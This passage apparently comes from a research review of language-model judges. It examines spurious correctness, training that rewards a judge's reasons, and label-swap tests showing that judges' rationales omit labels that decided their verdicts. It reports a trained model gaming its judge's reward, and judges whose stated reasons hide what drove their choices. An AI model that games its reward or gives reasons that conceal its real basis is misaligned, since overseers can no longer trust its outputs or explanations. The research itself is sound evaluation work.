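| RRM-32B | 74.7 / 59.0 | 88.5 / 36.7 | 65.1 / 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, label accuracy differs by less than eight points across these judges, while spurious correctness runs from 5.6% to 59.0%.

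The researchers conclude that thinking before answering reduces spurious correctness, which is true of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B. But DeepSeek-V3.2's spurious correctness rose with thinking on all three benchmarks, even though its verdicts became slightly more accurate. The researchers also report that larger or more advanced models do better, but this holds only loosely. GPT-OSS-120B has about thirty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, yet on two of the three benchmarks it gave wrong reasons for a larger share of its correct verdicts than Qwen3-4B did with thinking.

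### Two judges with the same accuracy

RRM-32B, a model trained specially for judging, and the general-purpose Qwen3-14B are almost equally accurate, with scores that differ by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each as a generative reward model to train the smaller Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. For every prompt, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's response with one that another model had written in advance. Qwen3-8B received a reward of +1 if the judge picked its response and −1 if not.

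The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the trained model also improved on separate tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation. With RRM-32B as the judge, the trained model's average score on those tests collapsed. It had learned to get higher rewards from RRM-32B without writing better responses.

The figures in the table may explain why two equally accurate judges could have such different effects. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had the right verdict with an accepted reason on 30.6% of pairs. On the other 69.4%, it was still right 64% of the time, well above chance. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B gives 53%, close to chance. RRM-32B may therefore have relied on shortcuts, such as neat formatting, that usually accompany a better response. Such shortcuts work on ordinary pairs but fail in training, because the model being trained can add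 the formatting without improving anything else. The calculation assumes that the grader was right to reject the rationales it did. If it rejected some good ones, RRM-32B would look more dependent on shortcuts than it is.

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues therefore compared more judges. Across them, the average test score of the trained models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs on which the judge had both the right verdict and an accepted reason, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with label accuracy.

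RRM-32B seems to account for much of that contrast. Among the six other judges for which Lai and colleagues publish detailed results, the correlation with label accuracy is 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE-Preference. The correlation with the measure that includes reasons is still higher, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. But six judges is a very small sample, and the researchers had trained two of them to give reasons that pass this test. The evidence favours checking reasons when a judge supplies rewards, though less strongly than the published correlations suggest.

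### Who wrote the reference reasons

All these measures depend on the reference rationale. In the *R-Align* tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and graded the judges' rationales against them. It was also one of the judges tested, and it had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three experts into a single reference. The other two datasets have labels but no comments, so Gemini 3 Pro was told which response had won and asked to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. The reference might then give invented reasons for someone else's choice, and a mistaken label would get a reference too.

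Gemini 3 Pro's low rate of spurious correctness on PPE-Preference looks suspicious. It agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, so if it had guessed whenever it couldn't find the reason, about 59% of its correct verdicts would have been luck, but its spurious correctness was 1.6%. Self-agreement may explain some of this, because Gemini 3 Pro probably gives much the same reasons when it picks a winner as when it is told that the same response won. But self-agreement can't explain most of the low rate, because the thinking version of GPT-5 had no such advantage and still scored only 6.9%. When these judges disagree with a label, they probably have a reason rather than guessing.

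Lai and colleagues compared the judgments of their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, with people's on 53 rationales, all written by Qwen3-14B for HelpSteer3 pairs. The grader's F1 score was 0.904. If about 60% of those rationales were acceptable, as Qwen3-14B's results suggest, a grader that accepted everything would have scored 0.75. The check supports using Gemini 3 Pro to grade other models' reasons on HelpSteer3, but it doesn't cover the references written from labels alone or Gemini 3 Pro's grading of itself.

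The researchers accept that a verdict can have several good reasons and that their test could reject a valid one. They argue that the reasons must be fairly objective in practice, because strong models rarely fail the test. But strong models could also agree because they learned from similar text and favour similar kinds of argument. The rates also depend on who wrote the references. On HelpSteer3, *R-Align* reports wrong reasons for 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, while Wang, Wang and colleagues found 26.1% when they matched its rationales directly against the experts' criticisms.

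Human comments avoid the problem of a model grading against its own reasons, but they are incomplete. In another example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". The merged list has three criticisms of this response: it makes a claim without evidence, fails to reject the user's story, and digresses into a discussion of metaphor. One of the three experts made only the first criticism, and so would have scored 33% even though the list included their own comment. A model's 0.4 may therefore be closer to one careful person's score than it sounds, but the paper gives no human score for comparison.

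The list also left out a useful remark. One expert had mentioned the name Douglas, presumably because Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it prepared the list. Later, as a judge, GPT-5 mentioned Hurd in its reasons and got no credit for it. It still scored 100% because it found all three listed points and recall doesn't penalize extra ones. But another judge could score lower if it used several of its five allowed reasons on good points missing from the list.

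The experts' comments may not state what decided their choices. An expert may prefer a response at first glance and look for reasons afterwards. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that asking annotators for reasons makes them compare the responses more carefully. If so, the reasons could influence the choice. Either way, a judge whose explanation matches the comments has given reasons that an expert thought worth writing down, but they may not be the reasons that decided the expert's choice or the judge's.

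### Planting the error

Researchers can avoid disputes about why one response is better by planting the flaw in the other themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues built a main set of 2,092 pairs this way, in addition to their 139 difficult pairs with planted errors. For the main set, GPT-4o rewrote a correct answer to include one deliberate mistake. It invented a fact, reversed a logical relationship, made a qualified statement absolute, or left out an essential condition. A judge's rationale passes if it identifies that mistake and fails if it is generic or names a different one.

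Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 100 rationales from each of seven judges, all for correct verdicts, and accepted 622 of the 700. A human annotator then reviewed all 78 rejections and 42 of the acceptances. The annotator agreed with all 42 acceptances but overturned ten rejections, six of which involved a missing condition. That leaves 68 rationales, or about 10%, that missed the planted error. The annotator could see the model's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement.

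This rate is lower than most HelpSteer3 rates, partly because the task is easier. The two answers are meant to differ in one important way, so a judge that finds a real difference has probably found the planted error. Ordinary responses differ in many ways, and a judge can base its choice on a minor one.

On 245 harder pairs that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, the share of accepted rationales ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages would be consistent with 4 of 9 rationales accepted for Gemini and 11 of 12 for Claude. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so these results don't support a ranking of the judges, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

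A judge that often picks the wrong response can still have a high share of accepted rationales, because the test covers only pairs that the judge got right. On the harder pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer only about 27% of the time, but 75.0% of its rationales for those correct choices passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right answer 89.7% of the time, and 85.7% of its rationales passed. Li, Liu and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate how often a judge gives both the right verdict and the right reason, and get 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

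## Training judge models to give better reasons

Judges sometimes reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, and how often they do depends partly on what their training rewarded. PandaLM learned by copying GPT-3.5's judgements. Developers later trained judges to prefer judgements with the right verdict, and then rewarded right verdicts directly. In 2026 several groups began to reward the reason as well.

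### Copying a teacher's judgements

Imitation training raises the probability of every word in a teacher model's judgement, so it rewards copying a false reason as much as copying a true one. Developers can improve the reasons only by choosing which judgements the student model copies. Auto-J's developers kept only the GPT-4 judgements that agreed with human labels. Prometheus 2, a judge model from 2024, also learned from GPT-4's judgements. Its developers trained one model to grade single responses and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights.

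Filtering out judgements with the wrong verdict removes only some of the bad reasons, because lucky guesses pass. If a teacher model finds the real reason in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest, the filter drops about 20 judgements and cuts the share of bad reasons from 40% to 25%.

Training judges to copy human reasons doesn't reliably help either. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to imitate human critiques from HelpSteer3, the dataset in which experts explained their choices. Averaged over seven benchmarks, label accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma 3 12B. One possible reason is that an expert's comment gives the conclusion of a comparison without the steps that led to it.

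### Preferring judgements with the right verdict

Con-J, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from pairs of judgements. The model writes several judgements of the same two responses, and the developers pair one that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one:

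loss = −log σ(β × [c(right) − c(wrong)])

Here c is how much training has changed the log probability of a judgement, β is a setting, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At the start, c is zero for both the right and the wrong judgement, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the right judgement by 3 and lowers that of the wrong one by 2, the loss falls to 0.47 when β is 0.1.

The wording of a rationale now matters more, because training makes phrases that tend to lead to wrong verdicts less likely. But a judgement still counts as good based only on whether its verdict matches the label. If the label favors the 12-minute egg and a judge picks it for its friendly tone, that judgement can still be used as a good example.

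### Rewarding the verdict alone

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements and gets a reward for each. An outcome-only reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. RM-R1, JudgeLRM and J1, three judge models from 2025, rely mainly on rewards for the verdict. RM-R1 first learns to imitate reasoning written by stronger models. J1 also gets a reward for choosing the right response in both orders of presentation.

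A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgements of one pair, and each gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes judgements with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a judge writes four judgements about the eggs, and three pick the right response. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The judgement that mentions the runny yolk gets the same +0.58 as one that cites the clearer style. If all four verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on the judge's training, even if only one of the judge's reasons is true.

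In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, outcome-only GRPO, which rewards only the verdict, worked about as well as DPO. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9% with GRPO and 65.8% with DPO, and Gemma 3 12B averaged 67.4% with GRPO and 66.9% with DPO.

Since the reward ignores the reasons, judges trained this way can end up with similar accuracy but reasons of very different quality. Lai and colleagues tested two 32B versions of RM-R1 on HelpSteer3, with label accuracies of 75.1% and 73.2%. Their spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts that came with a wrong reason, was 32.9% and 50.7%, respectively.

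### What outcome-only reward did to the reasons

Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, changing only the reward. One judge received the outcome-only reward. The other received a reward of 1 only if its verdict was right and a second model, the checker, found that its rationale named the deciding factors given in a reference rationale. The researchers used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare judgements within a group, but the outcome-only reward is still the same for all right verdicts.

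The table gives label accuracy and then spurious correctness, both as percentages.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and reason | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
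| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
| 14B, verdict and reason | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's verdicts slightly better and its reasons clearly worse. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and an accepted reason fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The 8B judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, its share of pairs with both a right verdict and an accepted reason rose from 62.4% to 66.1%. The researchers say outcome-only reward encourages superficial judging, but with one run at each size, it isn't clear why only the larger judge's reasons got much worse.

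Wang, Liu and colleagues also found a decline in a separate experiment, which measured rationale consistency, the share of the experts' points that a judge recovers. Outcome-only training lowered it from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. During training, the outcome-only judge chose the right response about as often as a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons, so it lost almost no reward for its poorer reasons.

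The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after outcome-only training. In the egg example, such a reason might say "Response 1 is clear and practical" and never mention the four-minute answer. The trained judge also relied more on style and on claims that a reader couldn't check against the responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge often decides first and then praises the winner. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with a judge that still compares the responses properly and no longer writes the comparison down.

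### Two ways to reward the reason

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a score for the rationale:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × rationale score

The rationale score is average precision, a measure from search-engine research that is higher when the best items come first. A checker matches the judge's reasons with the experts' points. Each matching reason contributes the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match, and the score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of expert points. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29.

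Wang, Wang and colleagues, who compared guessing by judges with guessing in mathematics, instead give a bonus for a good reason:

reward = 1 + λ × rationale score if the verdict is right, otherwise 0

The setting λ limits the bonus, and a judgement in the wrong format gets −1. Multiplying and adding give different advantages. The table uses four invented judgements of the egg pair, with invented rationale scores and λ set to 0.5.

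| Judgement | Rationale score | Outcome-only | Product | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: four minutes leaves the yolk liquid | 0.9 | +0.58 | +1.70 | +1.01 |
| Right: mentions cooling the egg | 0.2 | +0.58 | −0.28 | +0.37 |
| Right: has a clearer style | 0.1 | +0.58 | −0.57 | +0.28 |
| Wrong: mentions protein | 0.1 | −1.73 | −0.85 | −1.66 |

The product discourages right verdicts with weak reasons, though less strongly than it discourages wrong verdicts. The bonus encourages every right verdict, especially those with better reasons. If the checker is unreliable, the product does more harm than the bonus, because it can train the judge away from a good judgement that the checker wrongly scored low.

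In both methods, a judgement with the wrong verdict gets no reward for its reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed this restriction, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a judge rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, since nothing in the reward connected the two.

The product improved both the reasons and the verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on HelpSteer3. They tested them on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether judges detect small errors and avoid favouring a response for its attractive style. The table gives label accuracy in per cent.

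| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, verdict and reason | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B, verdict and reason | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains varied by subject. The 30B judge's score on JudgeBench's code pairs rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, while its score on mathematics stayed at 82.1%. The code scores match 32 and 40 correct out of 42 pairs, so the improvement is about eight pairs.

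The reasons improved much more on familiar material. Rationale consistency rose from 0.251 to 0.372 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.239 to 0.253 on creative writing, which other annotators had labelled. The outcome-only judge scored only 0.168 on creative writing, so for new kinds of task the reward mainly stopped the reasons from getting worse.

Average precision also has a loophole, because an extra reason at the end of the list can't lower the score and may raise it if it matches. Wang, Liu and colleagues allowed only five reasons when testing judges but set no limit in training.

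### Making a few human critiques go further

Most preference datasets have labels but no written reasons, so a method that needs human critiques can use only a small part of the available data. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained an additional model on HelpSteer3 to predict the reward a judgement would get if a human critique were available. They then used it to score judgements on other datasets. The full training set had 164,000 pairs.

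This scoring model has to keep learning during the judge's training, because a fixed scorer becomes less accurate as the judge's writing diverges from the judgements the scorer learned from. The researchers also tried mixing the two kinds of data without a scorer, rewarding reasons on the pairs with critiques and only verdicts on the rest. That judge did even worse, falling below one rewarded only for verdicts on every pair. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

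The paper reports that adding a reward for reasons raised the 7B judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven scores for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain was 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The reasons changed more visibly. On the HelpSteer3 test pairs, the judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. It wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

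The method in *EnGRICH* keeps more detail from each critique. One model writes a list of key points that a good comparison should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's rationale. With m, u and e as the three counts,

rationale score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a rationale matches three of five points, leaves one out and misstates another, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the misstated point too, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge receives this score as a bonus when its verdict is correct.

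The key points are also used when every judgement in a group is wrong, because all the rewards are then zero and the judge would otherwise learn nothing. The judge gets another try with the key points and the marks for one of its failed attempts, but not the right verdict. In the egg example, the marks might show that it missed the state of the yolk. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed attempt, and the judge learns to write the revision from the original prompt alone.

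Li, Wang and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. They also ran their own versions of the two earlier methods. The table gives average label accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Product, on the 12,000 critiqued pairs only | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonus with a learned scorer | 66.3 | 67.2 |
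| Bonus with key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In these runs, the earlier methods made almost no difference to the verdicts. Rival researchers may have tuned them less carefully than their inventors did. On Qwen3-4B, the product method also matched outcome-only training with a fifth of the data, which is some evidence in its favour.

The improvement from key points depends on the list-writing model continuing to learn while the judge trains. This model is rewarded when its key points rank right judgements above wrong ones. When the researchers froze it, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, below the 67.4% from outcome-only training. Rewarding reasons only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs also gave 67.4%. Removing the bonus but keeping the second attempts gave 68.2%, and 25.8% of right verdicts then had an unreliable critique, compared with 17.1% for the full method.

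### Listing the differences before choosing

*RIGHTDIFF*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), requires its judge to write the comparison in four steps. The judge lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, assesses both responses on each criterion, and then chooses the better response. For the eggs, it might list cooking time as material and the remark about protein as immaterial. Its criterion could be "gives a time that produces a firm yolk", which doesn't reveal the winner.

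The judge first learned this format by imitating demonstrations written by a much larger Qwen model. That model couldn't see the two responses while it wrote the criteria, which was meant to stop it from inventing criteria to justify a response it already preferred. The list of differences still quotes from both responses. The researchers discarded demonstrations with a wrong verdict or an inaccurate quotation. They trained the judge on 50,000 demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it got right in two to six of eight attempts.

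The reward is again a product. A checker matches the judge's differences and criteria one to one with K pieces of reference evidence from the demonstrations, and scores each match from 0 to 1:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores) / K

Only the judge's first K claims count, so it gains nothing by adding more. When Chen and colleagues removed this limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1 per pair of responses.

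They tested the stages on HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3.7-Max had written the reference evidence. Evidence recall is the share of that evidence the judge found. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Label accuracy | Evidence recall | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| Imitation | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome-only reward | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
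| Imitation, then verdict and reason | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Imitation produced most of the drop in spurious correctness. Outcome-only reward then reversed most of that drop while slightly raising accuracy, much as it had with the 14B judge in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Good demonstrations can therefore teach a judge to give better reasons, but later training can undo the improvement.

These rates are low partly because the judge learned what counts as a material difference from a Qwen model, and another Qwen model wrote the test answers. They don't show that human experts would accept the reasons equally often.

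### Effects on the models trained with these judges

A judge that gives better reasons should also provide better rewards, because the model being trained has fewer shortcuts to exploit. Lai and colleagues tested this by using each of their judges to train the same Qwen3-8B model. The table groups their eight tests by subject and gives average scores.

| Judge supplying the reward | Maths and science | Code | Instructions | Conversation | All eight |
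|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 67.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 63.6 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reason | 66.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 66.6 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 65.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reason | 68.0 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

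Rewarding the judge's reasons, rather than only its outcomes, raised the overall average of the model trained with that judge by 2.1 points for the 8B judge and 2.3 for the 14B judge. Outcome-only training made the 8B judge a slightly worse source of reward than it had been before training. No judge improved the model's mathematics and science. Nearly all the gains were in conversation, where other language models do much of the grading, so part of the improvement may be in qualities that language models rate highly.

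Other groups also found gains, mostly on writing and conversation. Wang, Liu and colleagues used their 30B judges to train another model and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. Its creative-writing score was 69.1% with the judge rewarded for reasons and 62.0% with the outcome-only judge, a difference well outside the margins of error. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

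Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the two trained models' responses directly. The model trained with their judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four language models acting as referees. Its results ranged from 57.7% wins and 34.4% losses with Gemini 3 Pro as referee to 49.5% wins and 44.0% losses with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The winning model's responses were shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

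In Li, Wang and colleagues' test, the trained model followed checkable instructions, such as a required format, on 87.1% of prompts, compared with 84.8% before training and 83.7% with an outcome-only judge. A program can check whether a response follows such instructions, so the result doesn't depend on another judge's preferences.

Chen and colleagues used their 8B judge to choose training pairs for DPO, and the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 56.4%. With pairs chosen by an existing scalar reward model, it rose to 55.1%. The researchers did not run the same test with an outcome-only version of their judge, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of rewarding reasons.

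Better critiques may also help when another model uses them to revise an answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite a small model's answers using only a judge's comments. On the programming test HumanEval+, the rewritten answers scored 87.2% with comments from their judge and 82.3% with those from the outcome-only judge, a difference of eight problems if the test has its usual 164. Gemini could probably have solved many of the problems itself, although the researchers instructed it to make only the changes the comments called for.

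### Comparisons with proprietary judges

Some claims to beat proprietary judges rest on comparisons with old models. Chen and colleagues write that their judge surpasses "leading proprietary LLM judges", but the ones they tested are GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Their 8B judge beat GPT-4o on RM-Bench, by 76.1% to 72.5%, and on the average of RM-Bench and RewardBench, by 81.1% to 79.6%. On RewardBench alone, their judge scored 86.1%, below GPT-4o at 86.7% and the scalar reward model ArmoRM at 90.4%.

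Their claim to surpass all open-source reward models doesn't hold up either. On RM-Bench, Li, Wang and colleagues list 79.5% for CE-RM, a 4B model, and Wang, Liu and colleagues list 83.1% for the 8B version of RewardAnything. The scores appear to be on the same scale, since Wang, Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list 72.5% for GPT-4o.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compare their trained judges' verdicts with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere in the same paper. The trained judges look less impressive against newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues' 32B judge averaged 73.0% over seven benchmarks, behind GPT-5 at 74.6% and o3 at 73.4%. In Lai and colleagues' HelpSteer3 results, the 14B judge trained on reasons was about as accurate as the thinking version of GPT-5 (76.3% and 76.0%), but its spurious correctness was 29.2%,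 compared with 11.7% for GPT-5. Training improved small judges' reasons, but they were still worse than those of a large 2025 model that had only a prompt.

### Can the checker be trusted?

A checker can pass its mistakes on to the judge. The risk is lowest when humans wrote the reference reasons, because the checker only has to recognise whether two sentences make the same point. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the judge with a Qwen model as the checker and used DeepSeek-R1 as the checker in the final test, so the judge couldn't have scored well just by exploiting the Qwen model's quirks.

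Lai and colleagues used reference rationales from Gemini 3 Pro in both training and testing, so their judge may partly have learned to give reasons like Gemini's. Using Gemini to check every judgement during training was too expensive, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B instead. Measured against Gemini's decisions, its F1 was 0.91 on RewardBench 2 and 0.84 on HelpSteer3. If 80% of the RewardBench 2 rationales were acceptable, as Qwen3-14B's results suggest, the 0.91 is only slightly better than the 0.89 that a checker would score by accepting everything.

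In *EnGRICH*, the models that write and check the key points share their weights with the judge. If those weights encode the false belief that four minutes sets a yolk, the key points, the check and the verdict could all repeat the error. Human labels limit the damage because a wrong verdict earns no reward, but a false reason for a correct verdict could still pass. *EnGRICH* used a different model, GPT-5.5, to measure the quality of the finished critiques, with human critiques as the reference.

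### What the extra supervision costs

Rewarding reasons makes training slower. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' runs, a training step for the 7B judge took 156 seconds when only the outcome was rewarded and 289 seconds when the reasons were also checked. Checking finished judgements while the judge was still writing others cut this to 196 seconds, 26% more than outcome-only training. For the 32B judge, the increase was 17%. The runs also incurred fees for GPT-5-mini, which compared the judge's critiques with the human ones.

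The judge needs the checker only during training. Li, Wang and colleagues found that their judge took about as long per comparison as the outcome-only version and wrote judgements of similar length. Chen and colleagues' four-step judge is slower than a scalar reward model because it writes out the differences and criteria for each comparison.

Human critiques are harder to cut back on. All three methods that learn from human critiques use those in HelpSteer3. Li, Wang and colleagues varied the number of critiqued pairs from zero to 12,000 and kept the labels the same. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as the number grew. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that writing reasons adds little work for annotators who already have to justify their choices, but this doesn't help with the many existing datasets that include only the winner.

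## Whether the reason states what decided the verdict

Rewarding a judge for its reasons teaches it to write the reasons an expert or a stronger model would write. It becomes more likely to name a real flaw in the losing response, but that flaw may have played no part in its choice. Suppose two responses explain how to hard-boil an egg, and the first says to cook it for 12 minutes while the second says four. The judge gives the first a 90% chance of being better and writes, "Four minutes leaves the yolk liquid." If someone changes "four minutes" to "12 minutes" in the second response and the judge still gives the first a 90% chance, its reason was correct but unfaithful, because the cooking time made no difference to the verdict.

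Measures such as spurious correctness can't show whether the stated reason decided the verdict, because an expert would have made the same point about the yolk. The order of the output doesn't show this either, since a rationale that comes after the verdict can still accurately describe what decided it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

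### Changing a label that shouldn't matter

In the standard test, the tester attaches an irrelevant label to each response, such as "written by an expert" and "written by an unknown source", and runs the judge. The tester then swaps the labels without changing the responses and runs the judge again. If the verdict follows the label and the rationales don't mention it, the rationales omit something that decided the choice. The approach goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which showed that when something in the prompt biases a model towards an answer, its written reasoning justifies the answer without mentioning the bias. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and found that reasoning models often followed it but rarely acknowledged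 it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. One set of labels gave the author as a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, and the other gave the date of writing as 2025 or 1950. Each judge gave its choice and then a brief reason.

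The researchers measured how far the labels moved the verdicts:

shift = (share of pairs where response 1 wins with label A) − (share where it wins with label B)

Response 2 always has the other label. The table gives the shift towards the first label in each row, in pairs out of 100.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
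| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

None of the rationales mentioned a label. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer on 72 pairs when the label dated it to 2025 and on 42 when the label dated it to 1950. The difference of 30 is a net figure. At least 30 verdicts changed, but up to 86 could have if some switched to the first answer when it was dated 1950 and offset switches the other way.

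The smallest shifts are weak evidence. Five fair coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time, so a shift of five pairs or fewer is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if every changed verdict goes the same way. Seven of the 17 results are shifts this small, including all four that put language models above unknown sources. But all 17 point the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The researchers also rank experts above humans, but they never compared those two labels directly.

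None of the 3,400 rationales from the 17 comparisons mentioned the labels, which is more striking than the ranking. The shifts add up to at least 180 pairs whose verdict changed when the labels were swapped. In at least 360 rationales, two for each pair, the judge therefore left out a factor that would have reversed its choice. In many of the others, the label may have made no difference, so there was nothing to report.

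The labels may be relevant, because an expert's explanation is more likely to be right and a scientific answer from 1950 may be out of date. That would justify the verdicts, but not rationales that leave the labels out. If the judge had good reason to use the date, it could have written that the older answer was probably outdated. The instructions may have discouraged this, since they told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to keep its reason brief.

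### Judges that mention the label

Some judges do mention labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are the same in both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The table gives the results for two kinds of label on LitBench. "Mentioned" is the percentage of rationales that refer to the label.

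| Judge | Newer date: shift | Mentioned | Educated author: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Qwen3-235B changed at least 74% of its verdicts when the labels "educated" and "uneducated" were swapped, but only 13% of its rationales mentioned education. At least 61% of its rationales therefore left out a label that decided the verdict.

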